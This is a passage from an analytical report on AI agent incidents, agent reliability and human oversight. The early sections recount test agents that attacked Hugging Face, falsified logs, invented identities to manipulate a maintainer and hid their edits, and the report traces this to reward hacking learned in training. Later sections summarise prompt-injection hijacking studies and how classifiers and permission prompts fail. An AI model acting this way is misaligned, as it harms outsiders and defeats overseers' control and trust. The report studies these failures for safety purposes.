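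When the attack gathered pace, 533 agents were already active on the board, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but argued that it would help the others. At least one declined because it judged the activity malicious. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. Agents falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the logs. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments, and the reasoning behind them concerned the automatic scorer, not human readers.

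### Warnings that people missed

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents began leaving one another notes during training in May, and around 26 May an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents generated so much traffic that the shared software service failed. OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator control of it, closed some of the gaps and restarted its tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response had not understood how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them.

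The attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. Most of the important ones had stopped the day before, when a large group of runs ended at once for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. OpenAI did not connect its tests to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public. While the attack lasted, the agents were in effect fully autonomous, although nobody had decided to make them so. OpenAI had logs and alarms, but nobody used them in time to stop the attack.

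### Other tests that reached real people

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

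The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a comparable failure in its own cyber tests, with 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes the institute's description of the worst sequence, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities and used them to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI said it had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way.

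Techdirt also reports that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to work together on their tasks. They made some edits under an account name that looked the same as an administrator's.

In all these tests, a developer or testing body set the goal, and the agents harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part. These outsiders included a company's engineers in the Hugging Face case and a volunteer in AISI's tests who thought they were dealing with other people. The tests exposed the public to the kind of dangerous behaviour that testing is meant to find before it reaches them.

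### Were the agents "rogue"?

Press coverage has often called such agents "rogue". Glyn Moody, who wrote the Techdirt article, objects that the word treats software as a person and hides the issues that matter. He doesn't regard the incidents as trivial, and his article also covers researchers who want AI development to slow down. The agents in ExploitGym were still trying to get a passing score on their assigned task, whereas "rogue" suggests an agent that has abandoned its orders for its own purposes.

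On this view, careless configuration accounts for much of what happened. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, large budgets and a shared service through which they could communicate, then restarted its tests after finding the service compromised. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured too. The technology chief of Modal, a cloud computing company, said that one of Modal's customers had let anyone on the internet run code in the customer's test environment (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agents used that environment to launch their attack. The PocketOS and *Agents of Chaos* cases also fit this view, because the agents could delete or send things that they had no need to touch. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*), and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune that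 the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is more pessimistic. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last. Her view fits facts that a loose configuration cannot explain. A gap in a network makes an attack possible, but it does not explain why hundreds of agents joined one they had described as unethical. The instructions for ExploitGym clearly stated that the agent should use only the specified weakness and would fail if it used another method. The softbot that Weld and Etzioni imagined destroyed files because nobody had told it not to, whereas these agents had a rule and put great effort into getting round it. The agent in AISI's tests, which invented identities, also did much more than use a gap that had been left open.

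OpenAI's findings connect the two readings. Its researchers reviewed the training of the model behind most of the attack and found that the model had sometimes been rewarded for cheating and exploiting its surroundings. One agent, for example, got hold of the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it into its answer and received full credit. Such behaviour became more common as training went on. So the agents were misaligned, meaning they pursued something other than what their developers intended, and the developers' training had encouraged this. Agents can be misaligned in this way without malice or a wish for independence.

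OpenAI's evidence suggests that agents' tendency to break out of their environment comes from the model, not only from how the environment was configured. If so, sealing the environment better would lower the risk, but the model would still look for other gaps. The tendency also depends heavily on the setting. In preliminary experiments, the same kind of test produced attacks on infrastructure less than one-hundredth as often when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. That result favours OpenAI's own products, and Wijk and colleagues did not check it.

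The cause is also partly unresolved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs produced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. The six-day investigation covered neither question.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

These cases show that certain failures can happen, but not how often. Calculating the rate requires the number of failures and the number of occasions on which one could have occurred. For agents, the count of failures is incomplete and the count of occasions is usually missing.

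Even in the best-documented case, the failure rate is uncertain. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but the company withheld some of the exact figures. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face would be 3.5 per cent of 20,000 agents, but only 1 per cent of 70,000. Neither rate would predict much, because the agents did not fail independently. They read the same messages and copied one another, so the attack could count as 700 failures or as one. AISI does report a total, and its 10 runs out of 122 come to about 8 per cent. But that rate describes one set of cyber tests, and an agent that books travel or answers customers' emails has very different incentives to misbehave.

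Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious weaknesses exist, for which one example is enough, and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. They did not record every failed attack, and several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The eleven cases in which something went wrong and the five in which the agents mostly held firm therefore do not amount to a failure rate of 11 in 16.

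Incident databases reflect publicity as well as harm. The AI Incident Database had collected twelve reports on the Hugging Face attack and six on an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal, but only one on an agent that reportedly broke into OpenAI's own chip-design server. An incident inside a company leaves little evidence for journalists to find. The OECD runs a similar monitor and warns in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that entries may contain errors and omissions.

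The collections also use different rules, so the same year of agent activity could produce very different totals. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database and Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* concentrate on agents. Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products, accepts only events that somebody has disclosed, checks each against a source and counts harm only when a real party suffered real consequences. Under that rule, the leaked Social Security number in *Agents of Chaos* is a demonstration, since its owner was fictional. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes events in which AI systems nearly cause harm, so a misread payment that a clerk stops in time would count.

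Companies mostly decide what outsiders learn. According to Techdirt, OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for many months before it became public. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that incident reports rely largely on public information, which leaves out an agent's chain of thought and browser history. Without these, it is hard to tell whether an agent received a bad instruction or made a bad decision. A developer that investigates thoroughly and publishes the results will also look worse than one that does neither. Wijk and colleagues say they were aware that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

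The most dramatic agent incidents come from tests, but almost all recorded AI incidents of any kind come from everyday use. MIT's *Incident overview*, which uses a language model to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database, places only 2 per cent of them before deployment. This small share does not show that testing is safe, because far more people use AI products than test them, and newspapers seldom learn what happens inside a laboratory.

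Test results do not translate directly to ordinary use. Testers switch off safeguards, set tasks that may be impossible and let agents work for days, all of which makes trouble more likely. Customers usually keep the safeguards, but they connect agents to real bank accounts and to email from strangers, and they run agents far more often. If safeguards made an attack a hundred times less likely in each run, a hundred times as many runs would still produce the same number of attacks. Anthropic's sample of tool calls provides a total against which mistakes in ordinary use could be measured, but the company estimated how many actions were irreversible, not how many were mistakes.

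## Can tests show that an agent is safe to leave unsupervised?

Before a firm lets a payment agent work without human approval, it needs to know how often the agent makes serious mistakes, whether anyone can predict them and how much one could cost. The agent's average accuracy on tests isn't enough to show this. Suppose two agents each handle 95 per cent of test invoices correctly. One fails on every invoice in a foreign currency and on nothing else, so the firm can send those to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. The other fails on one invoice in twenty with no pattern, so the firm can't tell which payments to check. An average also counts a misspelt reference and a payment to a fraudster as one failure each.

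### How small errors add up

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99.5 per cent of its steps right will complete a 200-step task about 37 per cent of the time (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To complete 99 per cent of such tasks, it could make only about one mistake in 20,000 steps.

This formula is too pessimistic for an agent that repairs its own mistakes. If the agent fixes a share r of its errors before they matter, the error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). Fixing four errors in five would raise the success rate on the 200-step task from 37 to about 82 per cent. But the agent can repair only the mistakes it can detect and undo. It can retry a failed search because the search returns an error message, but it may not notice a transfer to the wrong account, which returns the same confirmation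 as a correct one.

Errors also tend to come in groups. An agent that misreads a supplier's new invoice layout will probably misread every invoice from that supplier. For the same average error rate, grouping leaves more tasks with no errors, but the tasks that go wrong contain more of them, and the usual remedies, such as adding a second check, work less well. Two checks that each miss 10 per cent of errors will together miss 1 per cent if they are independent, but still 10 per cent if both rest on the same misunderstanding.

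Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* describes tests of routine office tasks in which retries produced the same wrong answer, models from rival companies failed the same task in the same way, and the agents reported success regardless. The best model completed 52 per cent of the tasks reliably. Toloka sells data and testing to AI developers, so its figures need independent confirmation. But if models generally share errors in this way, having a second model approve the first one's payments would add much less safety than it would if their errors were independent.

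### What a time horizon measures

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled human needs. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed at a given rate. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve of the agent's success against human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which this curve falls to 50 per cent.

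GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

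A 16-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work unsupervised for 16 hours. The figure refers to how long a person would take, and agents usually finish a task several times faster. Most of METR's tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they come with complete instructions and can be scored by a program. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Tests with complete instructions would not cover the earlier payment example, in which no document mentioned that the goods were broken.

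Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this difference is large and growing. Using data from inside OpenAI, he reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that its models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published the same detail. Company data may also understate improvement, because staff may give better models harder work. Still, records of real work come closer than a benchmark to what a firm needs when deciding whether to remove supervision.

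### From 50 per cent to 99 per cent

Nobody would leave an agent alone with a bank account if it failed half the time, so the horizon at higher success rates matters more. The simplest way to estimate it is to assume a constant failure rate, in which every minute of human work adds the same risk. If h is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

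Solving for 80 per cent success gives a horizon about 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon, and solving for 99 per cent gives one about 0.014 times the 50 per cent horizon. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would therefore have an 80 per cent horizon of about five hours and a 99 per cent horizon of about 14 minutes.

The measured 80 per cent horizons are shorter than this predicts. For GPT-5, the formula gives 44 minutes, but *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's measured value as 25 minutes. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50 per cent and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80 per cent. The formula predicts 4 hours 40 minutes for the 80 per cent horizon. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements, but the correction was far too small to explain the difference.

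The assumption fails because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied between runs on the rest. If an agent also consistently fails some short tasks, its success rate rises only slowly as the tasks get shorter.

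METR's own curve allows for this. In simplified form, it is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent figures imply a b of about 0.8 for GPT-5 and 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. With a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, the first value gives a 99 per cent horizon of about three and a half minutes, and the second gives about ten seconds.

None of these estimates is a direct measurement. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The shape of the curve is also in dispute. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty barely changed between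 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. An estimate for very short tasks therefore depends heavily on which curve the researcher chooses.

METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower rates. If a 99 per cent horizon of 14 minutes doubled every four months, it would reach an eight-hour working day in under two years. A horizon of ten seconds would take nearly four years. Even then, abandoning a task and emptying the account would count as the same kind of failure when the horizon is measured.

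### The same task, five times

Some of what the horizon leaves out is measurable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of their two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 research tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the others contained errors.

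The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time and changed the format of the data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another model checked the record for broken rules. The researchers used these runs to calculate twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

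The score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five of five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because the measure is meant to separate consistency from skill.

In the results published on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80 per cent, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Part of this contrast comes from how they built the score. Agents earn credit for failing consistently and for coping with faulty tools, which most models already did very well. A weak agent can therefore start with a fairly high score and have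 little room to improve.

The separate measures are more useful to a firm that wants to remove supervision. Recent models' confidence matches their average success rate better than before, but it often still does not distinguish the tasks they got right from those they got wrong. The tracker measures this by the chance that an agent rated its confidence higher on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A firm could not rely on such an agent to send doubtful invoices to the clerk.

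Newer models also broke fewer rules, but the most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, an error a payment agent must avoid. The best score for following the rules was 0.99, which means about one task in a hundred had a violation. Results also varied between kinds of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

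Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and one scaffold for each. The model that judged rule-breaking can make mistakes. The researchers also had to correct for agents finding GAIA's answers in a file or on public websites, and to fix an error in the first version of their consistency formula, which gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results.

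Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. Better models might become reliable without special effort, and they agree that a model that never fails is also perfectly consistent. But no current model is close to never failing on realistic tasks.

### Thirty thousand clean runs

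Suppose the firm will accept one serious wrong payment in 10,000 invoices. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below q, testers need enough clean runs to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/q

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, testers need about 30,000 runs without a serious failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one failure occurs, they need about 47,000 runs in total to support the same claim. Rabanser and colleagues did 130 runs of τ-bench for each model. Even if an agent had broken no rules in those runs, they could have concluded only that its violation rate was below about 2.3 per cent.

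An AI company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, so 30,000 short tests are feasible. A firm that receives 600 invoices a month would need more than four years to collect as many real cases. Making the tests independent is harder than running many of them. If testers run 300 sample invoices 100 times each, and the result depends mostly on the invoice, they learn little more than they would from running each invoice once. Even with no failures, those 300 runs would only establish a failure rate below about 1 per cent.

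The evidence also applies only to the version of the model that was tested, with the instructions, tools, permissions and invoices used in the test. A new version may fix some faults and introduce others. New versions arrive quickly. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Even when the model stays the same, its surroundings change, for example when a bank renames a field in its payment system or suppliers change their invoice format.

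Toloka found that new versions of an agent often keep old failures, so testers should check for them again after an upgrade. A clean record from before the upgrade is less useful, because the new version may have introduced other faults. Models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, a problem that Bengio and colleagues list among their research priorities. Even a very large number of clean runs may therefore overstate how safely an agent will act in real use.

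### When somebody wants the agent to fail

The rule of three also assumes that the test cases resemble a random sample of real ones, but fraudsters can keep trying different cases until they find one that works.

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. The testers gave the agent a legitimate task, such as handling email, and used prompt injection to try to make it do something harmful. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then used one set of office tasks to write new attacks for this model and tried them on another set, where the success rate rose to 81 per cent. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, chat and banking settings that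 they weren't designed for.

CAISI also repeated its attacks. Across five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious program or sending someone a security code, the average success rate rose from 57 per cent on a single attempt to 80 per cent after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one in 25 would almost certainly succeed. The average reached only 80 per cent because some tasks were much harder to induce than others. An attacker therefore gains from repetition, but even more from learning which harmful tasks the agent will carry out.

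Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, but newer ones have the same problem. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026), from the contest's organiser, Gray Swan, explains that the contest also tested whether an attacker could hide the hijacking from the user. If it were hidden, a clerk who relied on the agent's summary of its work might see nothing wrong.

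The models differed sharply in how often attacks succeeded, and the more capable ones were not always safer. Attacks that worked against the most resistant models often worked against less resistant ones too, but the reverse was less common. Testers can therefore reuse the attacks that beat the most resistant models to test other agents, but criminals can reuse them too.

The contest's emails came from hundreds of motivated attackers, so its results do not show how often ordinary emails would hijack an agent. But even a low average rate gives only limited reassurance about a payment agent. If a thousand firms use the same model with similar instructions, a fraudster who finds one message that works can send it to all of them.

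### A safety case for paying suppliers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Writing one makes it easier to see which parts of the argument rest on tests. For the payment agent, the claim might be that one named version, paying known suppliers up to €10,000 per invoice, will make fewer than one serious wrong payment in 10,000 and cannot pay out more than €20,000 in a day. "Serious" means a loss of more than €500 that the firm cannot recover. The claim lapses when the model, tools or permissions change.

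| Danger | Argument | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate or misread invoice | The agent rarely makes these errors, and a separate simple program rejects repeated invoices and amounts that don't match the order | 30,000 varied test invoices without a serious wrong payment; tests of the checking program | The test invoices resemble real ones, and the purchase orders are correct |
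| Forged bank details | The bank pays only accounts on a list that the agent cannot edit | Attempts by hired attackers to send money to a new account | Nobody tricks an employee into adding the forged account |
| Goods that arrive broken | The agent cannot pay until the warehouse has recorded an undamaged delivery | A comparison of past delivery records with later complaints | Warehouse staff record damage before the payment is due |
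| Many errors at once | The bank refuses transfers above the daily limit | The bank's written terms and a trial transfer | Somebody notices a run of errors before the limit resets the next day |

The weakest point is the record of broken goods. When the clerk approved payments, the warehouse could phone her, and nobody had to write anything down. Without her, the firm's safety depends on warehouse staff entering damage into a system they may never have used for this purpose. Testing the agent cannot show whether they will. The firm could find out by comparing a few months of phone calls with the delivery records before it removes the approval step.

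The two broadest protections, the list of accounts and the daily limit, do not depend on the model behaving well. Because the agent cannot change them, it is not fully autonomous in the sense used here. If the firm let the agent add suppliers and raise its own limit, the safety case would have to rely on tests of the agent's behaviour. Those tests could support a claim about misread invoices, but not one about an inventive fraudster. Current methods can therefore help to justify leaving a narrowly limited agent unsupervised, but they cannot show that an agent with broad access and no practical human check is safe.

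The failure rate in the claim is also a choice. Clerks make serious mistakes too, so the firm should measure how often. A limit of one error in 10,000 might be stricter than necessary, but unlike a clerk's errors, which stay within one firm, a flaw in a widely used model can affect many firms on the same day.

### Research that would make the evidence stronger

Tests need to resemble the real work more closely. Bengio and colleagues call for benchmarks that narrow the gap between an agent's reliability in tests and in real use. For example, the agent could read the firm's real inbox and propose payments, which researchers would compare with the payments the clerk continues to make. This would expose the agent to real invoices, awkward suppliers and missing information without giving it access to the bank. It would not show how the agent responds to the consequences of its own mistakes, because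 none of its payments would take effect. Researchers could test that in simulated firms, provided the simulations are isolated from real people and systems.

Better ways of estimating rare failures could reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose one email in 2,000 contains a forged change of bank details, and the agent handles 60 varied forgeries without a mistake. By the rule of three, it falls for fewer than 1 in 20 forgeries, so forgeries should succeed in fewer than 1 in 40,000 emails. Supporting the same claim with randomly chosen emails would take 120,000 tests without a failure. This method works only if the firm knows how common forgeries are and the test forgeries are as good as the real ones. CAISI's jump from 11 to 81 per cent shows how badly the second condition can fail. Researchers also need to find out which dangers they have left out, since the estimate includes no risk from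 types of failure that nobody thought of.

Re-testing everything after each update would be expensive, and nobody yet has a well-tested rule for how much of the old evidence still applies. Testers could reasonably start by running the old and new versions on the same cases and examining every difference. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals even when the agent stays the same, because its reliability may decline as the data and software around it change. Studies could then establish which changes are harmless and which mean the agent should be supervised again.

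Outside auditors need enough access to check all of this, but at present companies decide how much they get. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that METR's evaluation of GPT-5 relied partly on an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI filled in. The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, but they were still OpenAI's own statements. Access has since deepened. METR spent 11 weeks investigating AI research inside Anthropic and published its report in November 2026. But Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that the published version omitted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

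METR's capacity is also limited. A time-horizon evaluation normally takes at least one or two weeks, and by September 2026 METR had not published figures for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. For an agent such as the payment agent, several companies also hold different parts of the evidence. The model's developer knows what changed in the latest version, the company that built the agent has the test logs, and the firm has the payment records. An auditor would need all three to check whether the agent that passed the tests is the same one now making payments.

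## Can people still direct, stop and undo what an agent does?

Tests cannot show that an agent with broad access is safe, so a firm that uses one depends on people to catch problems the tests missed. These people can set the agent's goal, limit its permissions, approve individual actions, watch it work, stop it or reverse what it did. A clerk watching an agent process ten invoices can do all of these. If the agent works through the night and hands parts of the job to other agents, most of her influence comes from the decisions she made before leaving work.

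In a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues list ten principles for managing the risks of agents, which they collected from government guidance and AI companies' practice. They do not grade each principle, so the last column is an interpretation of their comments.

| Principle | What it prevents | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent using files, accounts or tools that its task does not need | Among the most mature; governments and companies largely agree, and products enforce it |
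| Traceable identity | Actions that nobody can trace to an agent or to the person who authorised it | Cloud companies already offer it; short-lived agents are harder to identify |
| Auditability | Actions that nobody can reconstruct afterwards | Wide agreement on automatic, tamper-evident logs; companies have built parts of this |
| Validated deployment | The release of agents whose failures nobody has studied | Methods are still developing |
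| Adversarial resilience | Hijacking through hidden instructions or compromised tools | Testing tools exist; the security of outside tools and services remains an open problem |
| Multi-agent stability | Errors that spread from one agent to others | Among the newest, with little settled practice |
| Runtime assurance | Drift away from the behaviour that testers approved | Some monitoring products exist; agents that change themselves remain an open problem |
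| Interruptibility | Harmful actions that people cannot pause, stop or reverse | Wide agreement on stopping; reversal is less developed |
| Legibility | Decisions that nobody can understand | Well established as a policy requirement, but technically difficult |
| Human oversight | Serious or irreversible actions without human review | Common in products, but approval prompts already work poorly |

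These principles address agents that malfunction or that somebody has misused or hijacked. Bengio and colleagues say the principles do not cover an agent that works exactly as its engineers built it to but effectively pursues the wrong goal.

### Goals and permissions

An agent's goal is easiest to correct while the person who set it is still there to answer questions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that is submitting receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent does not know the limit, so it asks whether it should look up the company's policy. If nobody is available to answer, for example at two in the morning, the agent must either wait or guess.

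Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations, but describes getting agents to pursue the right goals as one of the harder unsolved problems in the field. Delegation makes this harder. Claude Code can pass work to subagents, which are copies of the model working in parallel, and Anthropic is still looking for ways to let users follow and steer work that is no longer a single sequence of actions.

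Permissions limit an agent more firmly than a goal does, because they still apply if the agent misunderstands its instructions. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent has only the access its current task needs, and loses that access when the task changes. The payment agent, for example, could read the invoice inbox and propose transfers to approved accounts, but would never hold the bank password. In Claude's desktop app, users can choose whether to allow, block or require approval for each type of action. They might let Claude read their calendar but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

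Coding agents often run in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex starts with no network access and can edit files only in its current workspace. Claude Code's sandbox also restricts both file access and network connections, because an agent that escapes one restriction can use that access to bypass the other.

People can't list in advance everything an agent will need for a long task, so they tend to grant it too much access. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. Agents can also grant too much access. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access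 to billing records, it chose a role with full administrative control, and an automatic check caught the mismatch.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank work on AI security. Permission frameworks for agents ranked third in importance. One of the paper's writers co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, but the ranking came from the experts.

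### Approval fatigue

Bengio and colleagues define human oversight as requiring people to make decisions at set points chosen for their risk. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined the riskiest tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents let a person approve a proposed action or change its details.

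Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article from the maker of the code editor Cursor, observe that people stop reading an agent's permission prompts carefully after enough of them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, but this figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

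To measure the problem directly, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. During each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

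Fatigue during the session may explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but it cannot explain why about 83 per cent of testers approved a dangerous command early on. Some may have brought a habit of approving commands from their own work, or not understood the command. They also had less reason than usual to be careful, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own code. Fewer prompts would help, but people would probably still miss many dangerous commands.

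Users seem to pay more attention to plans. Claude Code can present its whole plan before it starts, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans. Many of them may want a different approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger. A plan also covers only what the agent expects to do, and the agent is more likely to meet something unexpected in a longer run.

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from users. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. A separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Replacing a person's approval with a model's moves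 the product closer to full autonomy, although users can still add rules about what the classifier must never allow.

The classifier blocked 937 of the testers' 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so using both checks would have blocked 89.6 per cent. In a separate sample of real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. That comparison is weaker because the two groups of users may have been doing different work and a model graded the harm.

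All of these results come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in longer unattended runs. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the classifier missed a far larger share of dangerous actions than the 17 per cent Anthropic had reported, partly because it did not check file edits. Ordinary work contains fewer ambiguous cases, so the test's miss rate would not directly apply to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

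### Earning fewer checks

Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts with frequent human checks and needs fewer as it builds a good record. The payment agent might first need approval for every transfer, then only for those above €500, and later only for new suppliers. Amazon's version also automatically reduces an agent's autonomy when the system detects a security problem.

An agent's good record on easy tasks is weak evidence of how it will handle hard ones. Suppose it handles 3,000 invoices without a serious error, but only 20 of them involve a change of bank details, which is where fraudsters will concentrate. Its overall error rate is probably below 0.1 per cent, by the rule of three. For changes of bank details, the 20 clean cases show only that the rate is below about 14 per cent.

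The record also depends on how the clerk checked the agent's work. If she approved almost everything without reading it, her 3,000 approvals are weak evidence that the agent is reliable. If she corrected the agent as it worked, the record shows how well the two performed together. Relaxing the checks changes the conditions too, because an agent that can pay larger sums without approval is a better target for fraudsters.

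A firm could reduce some of these problems by letting the agent earn autonomy separately for each type of action and by restarting the count after every model update. It could also occasionally plant a harmless false invoice to check whether the clerk still notices. The rarest and most expensive mistakes would still be hard to deal with because no firm will have many examples of them.

### Watching the agent and stopping it

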